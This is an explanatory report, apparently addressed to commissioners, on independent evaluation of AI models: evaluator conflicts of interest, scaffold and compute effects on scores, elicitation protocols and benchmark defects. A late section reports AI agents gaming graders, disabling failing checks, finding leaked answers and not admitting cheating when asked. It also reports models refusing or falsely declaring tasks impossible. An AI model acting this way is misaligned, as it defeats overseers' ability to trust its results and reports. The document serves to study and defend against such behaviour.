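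A conflict of interest can distort test results even when everyone is honest. Suppose the firm that built the library range for AISI later builds practice networks for a developer. It shares none of AISI's files, but one of its engineers habitually hides an administrator's password in a badly protected backup, and has done so in both the range and the practice networks. The developer's next model learns to look there, so it scores higher on AISI's secret range.

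Financial dependence on developers is the more familiar worry, and METR has largely avoided it. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months of 2026, roughly seven times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. But developers choose their reviewers, so an organisation whose work depends on access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, however it is funded.

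The published record suggests that this has not made METR timid. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access that autumn. Then, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is decent evidence against the crude version of the worry, but it comes from one relationship. Cases that would count on the other side are mostly invisible, such as an evaluator that was never invited back or a paragraph that somebody toned down in draft.

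Accenture is harder to defend under Anthropic's own criteria, which say an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Their combined investment would be about $400 million a year, or forty times the American centre's budget. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust AI. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

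### Scarce expertise, and what might help

The main reply to these concerns is that few people can do the work. If governments refused to hire anyone who had worked for a developer, they would lose many of the people who know how these tests go wrong. A researcher who has spent three weeks breaking OpenAI's monitoring system is a better adviser to AISI because of that experience.

Even the evaluators that developers let in are short of time and staff. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued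 OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar complaint about Anthropic's arrangement, arguing that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

Developers also have reason to be careful about whom they let in. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR tries to earn trust by letting only the researchers evaluating a non-public model see what that model writes (METR, 2026).

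I find it hard to see that scarcity justifies everything developers ask for, however.

Scarcity explains why the same organisations appear on both sides, but it doesn't justify letting a company approve each evaluator's staff or hold back a finished review.

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it is becoming more common. It doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but it lets readers take the conflict into account. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

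Under accreditation, a public body would decide which evaluators are competent and independent enough. That would help a small institute that can't judge suppliers itself. But accreditation also faces Cotra's difficulty, because the accrediting body needs agreed methods to examine evaluators on. Strict entry rules could also shut out newcomers in a market that already has too few suppliers.

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and an independent board would assign the evaluators. No company could then reward a friendly evaluator with another contract. The fund couldn't force a company to grant access, so it would work best alongside a legal right of access like the AI Office's.

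A government commissioning tests doesn't have to wait for these schemes. It can require a supplier to name its developer clients and to keep engineers who know the held-out tasks off those clients' projects for a year or two. It can also reserve the right to publish the results itself.

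## How much do the scaffold and the compute budget change the result?

An evaluator has to choose a scaffold for the model and decide how long to let it work. Either choice can change a score more than a new version of the model does. Evaluators therefore work hard on *elicitation*, bringing out a model's best performance, but they disagree about how much of it a fair test should include.

### Inside a scaffold

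ReAct, the standard single-agent design, uses the same loop as the library agent, with a reasoning step before each tool call. The model chooses each action based on the last result, which researchers call an observation. The loop doesn't require the model to stop and consider the whole job, so an agent can submit the library table without having looked for half-loaded records.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a planner-executor scaffold in which the model writes a plan without any tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. A plan for the library task would probably end with a check of the daily totals, which would expose the double counting. But the model writes the plan before seeing the half-built table, so it can't plan around the table's contents. Starace also tested a scaffold with three roles, in which a planner divides up the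 task, an actor does the work, and a rater reviews progress and either ends the run or sends the work back.

Long tasks need some form of memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, used compaction. Once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the model wrote a summary and the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with it. In some of Starace's runs, the scaffold dropped the oldest tool outputs instead. Either method can lose something important. A summary of the library run might mention that the agent had fixed the script but omit that the first load stopped partway through 3 March.

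The scaffold also determines what happens after a failure. It may return a malformed command to the model with an error message, and it may allow more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per run, but ended the run when a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

### Where institutes get their scaffolds

In the second track of its November 2024 bounty, AISI offered to buy or license scaffolds that improved performance on planning, execution and coding tasks, because it wanted to test the upper limits of models' abilities. Developers had to deliver each scaffold as an Inspect solver with its tools. AISI had a list of existing scaffolds it wanted rebuilt in Inspect, and it also invited new designs.

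The terms suited task authors better than scaffold developers. Only task authors were offered the £2,000 for computing costs. Scaffold developers may need more money for computing, because the only way to show that a scaffold helps is to run many tasks with and without it.

AISI does not appear to have published the outcome of this track. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no title about a scaffold it had bought or licensed. It may have acquired some without announcing them, or found nothing worth paying for. The idea may also have lost its appeal because a scaffold written in 2024 compensates for the weaknesses of 2024 models, and some of that work becomes useless, or even a hindrance, once models can plan and correct themselves. For their large 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple ReAct-style scaffold in Inspect with Inspect's own compaction method.

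The other source of scaffolds is the developers' own agent products. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR supplied some baseline agents but assumed that AI companies would have much better ones, mentioning browsing, vision and the handling of long contexts. Institutes now test finished agents too. In April 2026 AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes, and in October it reported on whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Commercial agents are what most users have, and their makers have tuned them to the model. But a company can change its product between two tests, and a tester who can't read the code will struggle to tell whether the model or the scaffold changed the score.

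### Comparisons of scaffolds on the same tasks

Starace used GAIA, a set of questions that test general assistants on web browsing, file reading and reasoning in several steps. Five models each attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each of the three scaffolds. Starace had registered the predictions before collecting any data.

The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs that a fault in Anthropic's API interrupted. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

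The tools also differed. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of the others' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools and had similar effects for Opus, so some or even most of the 28 points could be due to the tools. Comparing the two planning scaffolds with each other shows the effect of structure more clearly. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86% with the planner-executor and 75% with the three roles. On the easier ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% with the planner-executor, clearly less than with either other design. So a scaffold's structure matters even when the tools are identical, but a structure that helps one model can hurt another.

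Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to their scaffold. On the easier questions, this held for the Claude models once the interrupted runs were removed, with gaps between scaffolds of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three. GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace also expected planning to help most on questions with attached files, but it didn't.

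Making more tool calls did not lead to better results. On the harder questions, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about six for planner-executors. When a tool call failed partway through, ReAct agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for agents with a rater. The cost per correct answer ranged from $0.23 to $1.20 depending on the model and scaffold, so a tester who chooses a poor scaffold can pay more and still underestimate what a model can do. These results are limited because Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. With it on, models might plan well enough on their own that a planning scaffold would help less.

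Other researchers have measured similar effects on other tests. Starace reports that Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on a set of software repairs and got 33% with low elicitation and 62% with high elicitation. Ndzomga compared 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that scores changed but the ranking of systems stayed stable. That stability does not hold everywhere, so a commissioner who wants only a ranking cannot assume that the scaffold won't affect it. Gringras, with more than 62,000 runs, found that the scaffold had little effect on measured safety once the format of the questions was the same.

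### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends partly on how few actions it needs. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, runs models in two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for long conversations. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compact older material.

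ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for OpenAI's September 2026 model. The blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's results for the two models that followed in November. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from July, when OpenAI ran the adapted version itself.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's features |
|---|---|---|
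| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, for $26,100 | 99.9%, for $18,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, for $5,500 | 98.2%, for $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, for $24,200 | 100%, for $4,100 |

Replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra added about 8 points in the standard harness, while changing the harness added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's best score. The harness also changes the measured gap between models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 15 points in the standard harness and by less than 2 with the adapter.

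A weak scaffold can use up a compute budget as well as hide an ability. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra seems to have spent a lot of effort working things out twice, much like a player who has to restart from a written note after every move. Its score there depended heavily on how much reasoning ARC Prize asked for, rising from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, and it used about half as many tokens on the games it solved both ways.

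The harness has also reversed a ranking. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a dispute over whether the official harness had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. If so, the same rules gave the two models unequal conditions. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted that this would mean testing companies under somewhat different settings, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

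This is why it is important to label each score with its harness, but the label is easily lost. ARC Prize's summary table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, an apparent gain of 92 points. In the standard harness, the gain was 55 points. That is still remarkable, but a government using the table to judge the speed of progress would credit the model with about 37 points that came from the harness.

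### A protocol for elicitation

If results depend this much on how well testers set up a model, testers need a method for doing it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, summarises a checklist that the institute had spent two months introducing across its teams. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. METR's 2024 guidelines cover many of the same topics and are more specific about how to treat failures.

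Suppose AISI has 40 data-repair tasks like the library one and wants to know how capable a new model is at such work. Under AISI's checklist, researchers establish a baseline, which could be the model in an ordinary ReAct loop, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a pilot study. If the model solves 38 of the 40 tasks in the pilot, better prompts can't raise the score much and the team needs harder tasks.

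Researchers must keep the tasks they use to improve the scaffold (which METR calls the dev set) separate from those they use for the final score (the test set). With 20 tasks in each, the team can read every failure in the dev set and change the prompts and tools as often as it likes. If the same tasks were used for both purposes, somebody might notice that the model forgets about half-loaded tables and add a reminder to the prompt. The score on those tasks would then rise because the team had given the model part of the answer. AISI's checklist also covers differences between the two sets, because a scaffold tuned on small tables may do badly on large ones.

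In the next part, which AISI calls craftsmanship, researchers look for and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. These failures are common enough to be worth looking for. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faults in tool use from a review of 6,390 transcripts.

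METR would have the team sort the remaining failures according to how easily somebody could fix them:

- A *spurious* failure has nothing to do with ability and has a simple, general fix. The scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, for instance, or the model stops to ask a human for approval when no human is there. The team fixes these even in the final test. It can rerun the task, repair the problem and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.
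- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands how the script merges its records. The team tries to reduce such failures on the dev set and leaves any that occur in the test set.
- A *tradeoff* has a fix that helps on some tasks and harms others. An agent that checks every row of the table may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes elsewhere. The team can repair these in the final test, or work on them only in the dev set and then accept what remains.

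The team can stop working on the dev set once it has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

The line between these groups isn't always clear. Cut-off instructions are a bug, but when a scaffold shortens long outputs and so obscures a key detail, METR classes that as a tradeoff, because showing everything would fill the model's context. METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the groups behave as described, and it called its recommendations reasoned guesses.

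Counting a spurious failure as a success makes sense when estimating danger, because a determined user would quickly fix the same problem. The score then estimates what the model could do with moderate further work, and it can be higher than anything the tester observed. This also gives the tester some discretion, and METR worried mainly that a developer would use it to make a model look safe. Its rule is that decisions to exclude or repeat runs should not lower the total. The rule doesn't stop a contractor from making a model look more dangerous, which is a temptation if they expect a government to be more interested in alarming findings.

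METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a well-known model to check whether the score is plausible. The evaluators then read every imperfect run in the test set, explain the failures, and state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would try to prove them wrong. This is the most convincing test of elicitation, and a commissioner could arrange it by paying a second firm a modest sum to beat the first firm's score.

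AISI's checklist effectively ends with record-keeping, in which researchers use common formats and report failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that the next team doesn't repeat the failures. They also consider who might use such techniques. A teenager with a chatbot subscription and a state agency with its own engineers can get different performance from the same model, so a single "best" score may describe only what the agency could achieve.

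According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of how long a task agents can complete, and did lighter work on the rest. An institute that put that much effort into each of a dozen models a year would need about half of one engineer's time for tuning alone. If it spends less time tuning scaffolds for models that seem less important, those models will also tend to score lower.

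### What a larger compute budget reveals

Even a well-tuned agent fails if it runs out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. Later that year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended that work to software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

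Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short cyber exercises only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. AISI's simulated corporate attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute job to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones an institute cares about most.

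The token budget has a large effect on estimated time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For frontier models on cyber tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, the larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. For example, a doubling time of five months at the small budget would be roughly three months at the large one.

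AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues' paper contains the underlying experiments and shows how much that figure depends on the starting budget. They estimated the budgets that published evaluations typically allow and measured the average gain from exceeding them.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (top of range) | Extended budget | Average gain |
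|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On software tasks, a tester who already uses the more generous published token budgets would gain very little from a larger one. The 25% is the loss from stopping at 1 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running a program or trying an exploit, and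 helps little where it gets no useful feedback.

In the experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted up to 100 tasks per benchmark in the same scaffold, with ten runs per task. In half of the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

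Whether that feedback is realistic depends on the threat. Someone attacking a network usually knows when an attack has worked, whereas someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may not find out which of five versions is right, or may find out too late. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any of a run's answers was correct, even in the runs without feedback. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. In the library task, an agent that submits twenty versions of the table, only one of them correct, would pass under the more generous rule even though its work would be useless to the library.

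A larger compute budget makes testing more expensive. The study's cyber exercises comprise 71 tasks, each run five times. At $2 per million tokens, an invented but reasonable price, testing a model would cost at most about $1,800 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, and at most $35,500 with a limit of 50 million. An institute can afford the larger sum for an important model, but it probably won't spend that much on every model and every suite. METR (2026), in a note on measuring models' abilities, suggests a sensible way to limit spending. If the score has levelled off at a reasonable level of spending, a raw score is enough. If it is still climbing steeply, the tester needs a measure that takes spending into account.

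AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets. It is trying to define the smallest budget that is still informative by checking whether more tokens let the models solve any more tasks. It is also working on ways to predict results at larger budgets from results at smaller ones. If those methods work, they will help small institutes most.

### What ten tries are worth

Spending a budget on one long run can give a different result from spending it on several short ones. If an agent succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching 95% would take 29 attempts. A 10% success rate is therefore not low for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed.

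Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose the 10% is an average over 100 tasks. If the agent has a 10% chance on every task, ten tries should solve about 65 of them. If it always solves ten tasks and never solves the other 90, ten tries still solve only ten. If it has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, ten tries solve about 45. The average is the same in all three cases, so a tester has to repeat each task to tell them apart. Attempts also fail together when they share a cause, such as a scaffold that always drops the log line with the missing column's name. Starace allowed for this kind of dependence by treating all the attempts on a question as one block when calculating the margin of error.

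Later attempts can succeed more often than independent attempts would if the agent learns from earlier ones, for example by remembering what went wrong. They can succeed less often if a failed attempt changes the environment. A clumsy first attempt on the library task might overwrite the branch files, and a clumsy first attack on a real network might lock the account or alert a guard. A tester who resets the environment before each attempt gives the agent a fresh start that a real attacker may not get.

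Dividing the budget among separate runs works poorly for some tasks. Thirty runs of 1 million tokens use as much compute as one run of 30 million, but they would not help on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on questions that need no working environment, and least on tasks where the agent builds up its work step by step.

The way a tester summarises repeated runs can conceal a weak but real ability. In one analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would meet that standard only 8% of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in ten tries. The rule works well for tracking steady progress, but an institute that wants to know whether something can happen at all should also report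 single successes, after reading the transcripts to confirm they are genuine.

### One common scaffold or each model's best

Using a common scaffold rules out differences between scaffolds as an explanation for differences between models' scores. If two firms test two models, each in its own preferred scaffold, nobody can tell whether the better score is due to the model or to the firm's engineering. A common scaffold is also cheaper, since the institute maintains only one piece of software, and it makes next year's results easier to compare with this year's.

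Using the same scaffold for every model does not make a test neutral. Starace's three-role design helped the Claude models on harder questions and did little for GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so choosing it as the standard would have favoured Anthropic. A deliberately plain scaffold is not neutral either, though its bias is less obvious, and OpenAI made this complaint about ARC-AGI-3. A common scaffold shows how models compare under those conditions, but the comparison may not hold under others.

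Using each model's best scaffold suits a different purpose. A government that wants to know whether a model could help somebody attack a power station learns little if the model fails in a scaffold that no competent attacker would choose. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that testers should always judge outputs by the same criteria, but that whether they should also standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. It asks them to record every change they make while improving the setup, why they made it and what effect it had, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

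The weakness of this approach is that a team can't know whether it has found the best scaffold. Its result is the best it could get in the time it had, so the model's true ability may be higher. Two such results are hard to compare unless the teams made similar efforts, and even a large effort can miss something simple, like the setting that keeps a model's reasoning between requests.

| What the commissioner wants to know | Scaffold | Compute budget |
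|---|---|---|
| Which of several models is stronger? | One common scaffold, with a second as a check | The same range for every model |
| How fast is the frontier advancing? | One that stays fixed, plus the best current one | The same range every year, including large budgets |
| Could a skilled attacker cause serious harm with this model? | The best that a capable team can build | Raised until the score levels off |
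| What could an ordinary user do with it? | The product as sold | What such a user would pay for |

Many government tests fall under the third row, because the institutes exist mainly to find dangerous abilities. The budget for these tests need not be unlimited, but it should allow for falling token prices. AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, others will be able to bring out abilities that only a wealthy organisation could afford to bring out before. A model with downloadable weights will still be available then.

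An institute can often afford to answer two of these questions at once. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether the headline figure changes. For a purchased evaluation, the contract could require the supplier to run the institute's plain scaffold on every task and its own best scaffold on a sample, with the tuning time stated. If the two scores are close, the institute can rely on the cheaper scaffold for a while. If they are 30 points apart, the plain score is a poor guide to what the model can do, and the institute should pay for more elicitation before it tells a minister that the model is harmless.

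## How can a commissioner tell whether an evaluation is sound?

A good scaffold and an ample compute budget cannot make up for a faulty test. Faults are easy to miss because a bad task still produces a score. Since 2025, several research groups have audited public agent tests and found serious defects in most of those they examined closely. Government institutes' private test suites get much less outside scrutiny, so commissioners have to arrange the checks themselves.

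### Six kinds of defect

The library task could mislead its buyer in any of these ways.

| Defect | In the library task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or unsolvable task | The scorer expects a sort order that the instruction never mentions | Score too low |
| Shortcut | The finished table is in the sandbox | Score too high |
| Unreliable grader | A grading model believes the agent's confident message | Either |
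| Weak human baseline | Only the engineers who finished quickly count | Task looks easier than it is |
| Model recognises the test | The agent takes more care than it would in a real library | Either |
| Wrong skill | The buyer treats the score as evidence about hacking | Score right, conclusion wrong |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats the first three defects as breaches of two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested (task validity), and the scorer should pass a run if and only if the agent solved the task (outcome validity). The team, which included four AISI researchers, turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how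 their makers reported results.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a supplier delivers 100 tasks, of which 10 have no solution and 5 have a shortcut. An agent that solves 60% of the 85 valid tasks passes 51 of them, and it also passes the 5 with shortcuts, so it scores 56%. That is only four points below its success rate on valid tasks, so the score gives the buyer no reason to suspect that 15 tasks are defective. If 15 tasks had shortcuts instead of 5, the agent would pass 45 of the 75 valid tasks plus those 15, and would score exactly 60% even though a quarter of the tasks were faulty.

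In general, if a share *u* of the tasks is unsolvable and a share *c* has shortcuts that the agent always takes, an agent that succeeds on a share *p* of the valid tasks scores *p*(1 − *u* − *c*) + *c*. With the original faults (10% of tasks unsolvable and 5% with shortcuts), an agent that can do 10% of the valid tasks scores 13.5%, and one that can do 95% scores about 86%. The faults raise the weak agent's score and lower the strong agent's, so an 85-point difference in ability appears as about 72 points.

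These defects can also reverse a ranking. A second agent might solve 52 of the 85 valid tasks, one more than the first. If it also solves three of the five tasks that have shortcuts, without using the shortcuts, it scores 55% and comes second.

### Audits of tasks and their scoring rules

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real faults in open-source software. OpenAI made it in 2024 by having three engineers review every candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers looked at each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4% of those tasks, even though the benchmark had seemed about as carefully checked as a public one could be.

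That percentage applies only to tasks the model found hard, so it can't be extended to all 500. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because nobody re-examined the other 362. In just over a third of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a function name the instructions never mentioned. In almost a fifth, the tests checked for features the instructions had left out.

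An audit of failures will mostly find tasks that are too strict, because it doesn't check wrong answers that passed. Zhu and colleagues cite separate work in which agents passed about 5% of the same benchmark's tasks without a correct repair, so the hypothetical suite of 100 tasks above is plausible.

Tasks can also break after their makers have tested them. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a desktop computer, relied on live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues checked it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section, making one agent's score there 28 points too low.

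Having six engineers read every task is expensive, so several groups have tried using AI agents to audit tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major defects in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of agent tasks. Safety and alignment was the worst category, at 42.2%, which is a concern for institutes whose main subject is safety. When the researchers removed the flagged tasks, average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, rose by nearly 10%.

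The auditor makes errors, which limit how far these figures can be trusted. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, so some of the flagged tasks are fine. The auditor also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently repaired. The false alarms and misses may roughly offset each other in the total, though the two checks used different benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar auditor, which found 13 of 24 known faults in a set of biology tasks, while the Claude auditor found 15. A buyer could use either tool to decide which tasks a person should read first, but neither is accurate enough to accept or reject a task without human review.

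### Credit without the skill

In December 2025 the American centre, then still called CAISI, published the results of searching its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, count a run as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built. The model need not have broken a stated rule or intended anything improper, because the exploit spoils the measurement either way.

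An agent can pass a test without doing the intended work through solution contamination or grader gaming. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives the answer away. Some agents found published walkthroughs for the security puzzles in Cybench, and others looked up newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task. Some agents hid a software fault by switching off the check that had revealed it. Others were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server but crashed the server by overloading it instead.

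Successful cheating was rare in most of these tests. It occurred in 0.3% of runs on Cybench and, on SWE-bench Verified, in 0.1% (contamination) and 0.2% (gaming). On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, the test with the servers, the rate was 4.8%. All four figures are lower bounds, because people confirmed each case but the search may have missed others.

An average over many models can also understate the problem for one of them. According to CAISI, all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, which gamed the grader on 1% of its tasks. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks, so the fault lay with the tasks.

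CAISI noticed that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model it tested on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none guessed right. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may succeed more often. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating on its cyber exercises had attempted it, including Claude Mythos Preview and three of OpenAI's recent models. AISI also found, as quoted by CyberScoop, that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. A tester therefore has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

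The rates above describe what agents did unprompted. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much cheating a test would allow. Its system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to get the highest possible score without doing any of the work. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks. Even an agent that does nothing can pass some tasks. Zhu and colleagues ran one on τ-bench, a test of customer service, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed because some requests were impossible and, for those, the scorer checked only that the booking records hadn't changed.

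Popular tests can have serious flaws that let agents cheat, and how often agents exploit them varies widely. CAISI found low rates of cheating in its own logs, but Wang, Li and colleagues report that METR saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheat in more than 30% of runs. A buyer can't assume that a low rate on one suite will hold for another suite or for the next model, and can't detect a rise in cheating from the score alone. Many of these flaws can be fixed. The BenchJack team alternated between attacking and repairing four of the better-designed benchmarks, and cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly all to under 10%. Zhu and colleagues found that CVE-Bench was accepting attacks that only looked right in a log file, and that correcting this one check removed an overestimate of about 32 points.

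CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes changes to its own tests. Its coding tests now run without internet access, and its cyber tests let agents install software and visit only approved sites. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because human security researchers look things up all the time and a real attacker's agent would too. CAISI also rewrote its instructions. Agents on CVE-Bench may now inspect the target's source code, which an old rule had seemed to forbid, but a run fails if the agent crashes the server without using the specified vulnerability. A rule like this needs enforcing, because otherwise it penalises only the models that obey it.

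### What transcripts reveal

Some faults come from how a model responds to a test, and even a perfect task would not prevent them. UK AISI found several in a transcript study it published in October 2025. Nine models each attempted 71 security puzzles ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The pass rates looked normal, with newer models solving more puzzles than older ones.

About 30% of one model's transcripts were suspiciously long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology and a refusal. It sent them through the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI could not say whether this model could solve the puzzles it refused. Three other models tended to give up partway through and write long messages that declared the task impossible or asked a user for help. Two models hardly used their extended reasoning, even though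 AISI had set it to high.

AISI found the worst of these problems by counting messages and searching for stock phrases, which costs almost nothing. It then had another model scan individual messages for signs such as a request for help. Scanning 90 transcripts for ten such signs cost about £300. Scanning all 6,390 at that rate would have cost about £21,000, so it makes sense to start with the cheap checks. AISI only spot-checked the scanner's output and said that proper statistical validation would have been better.

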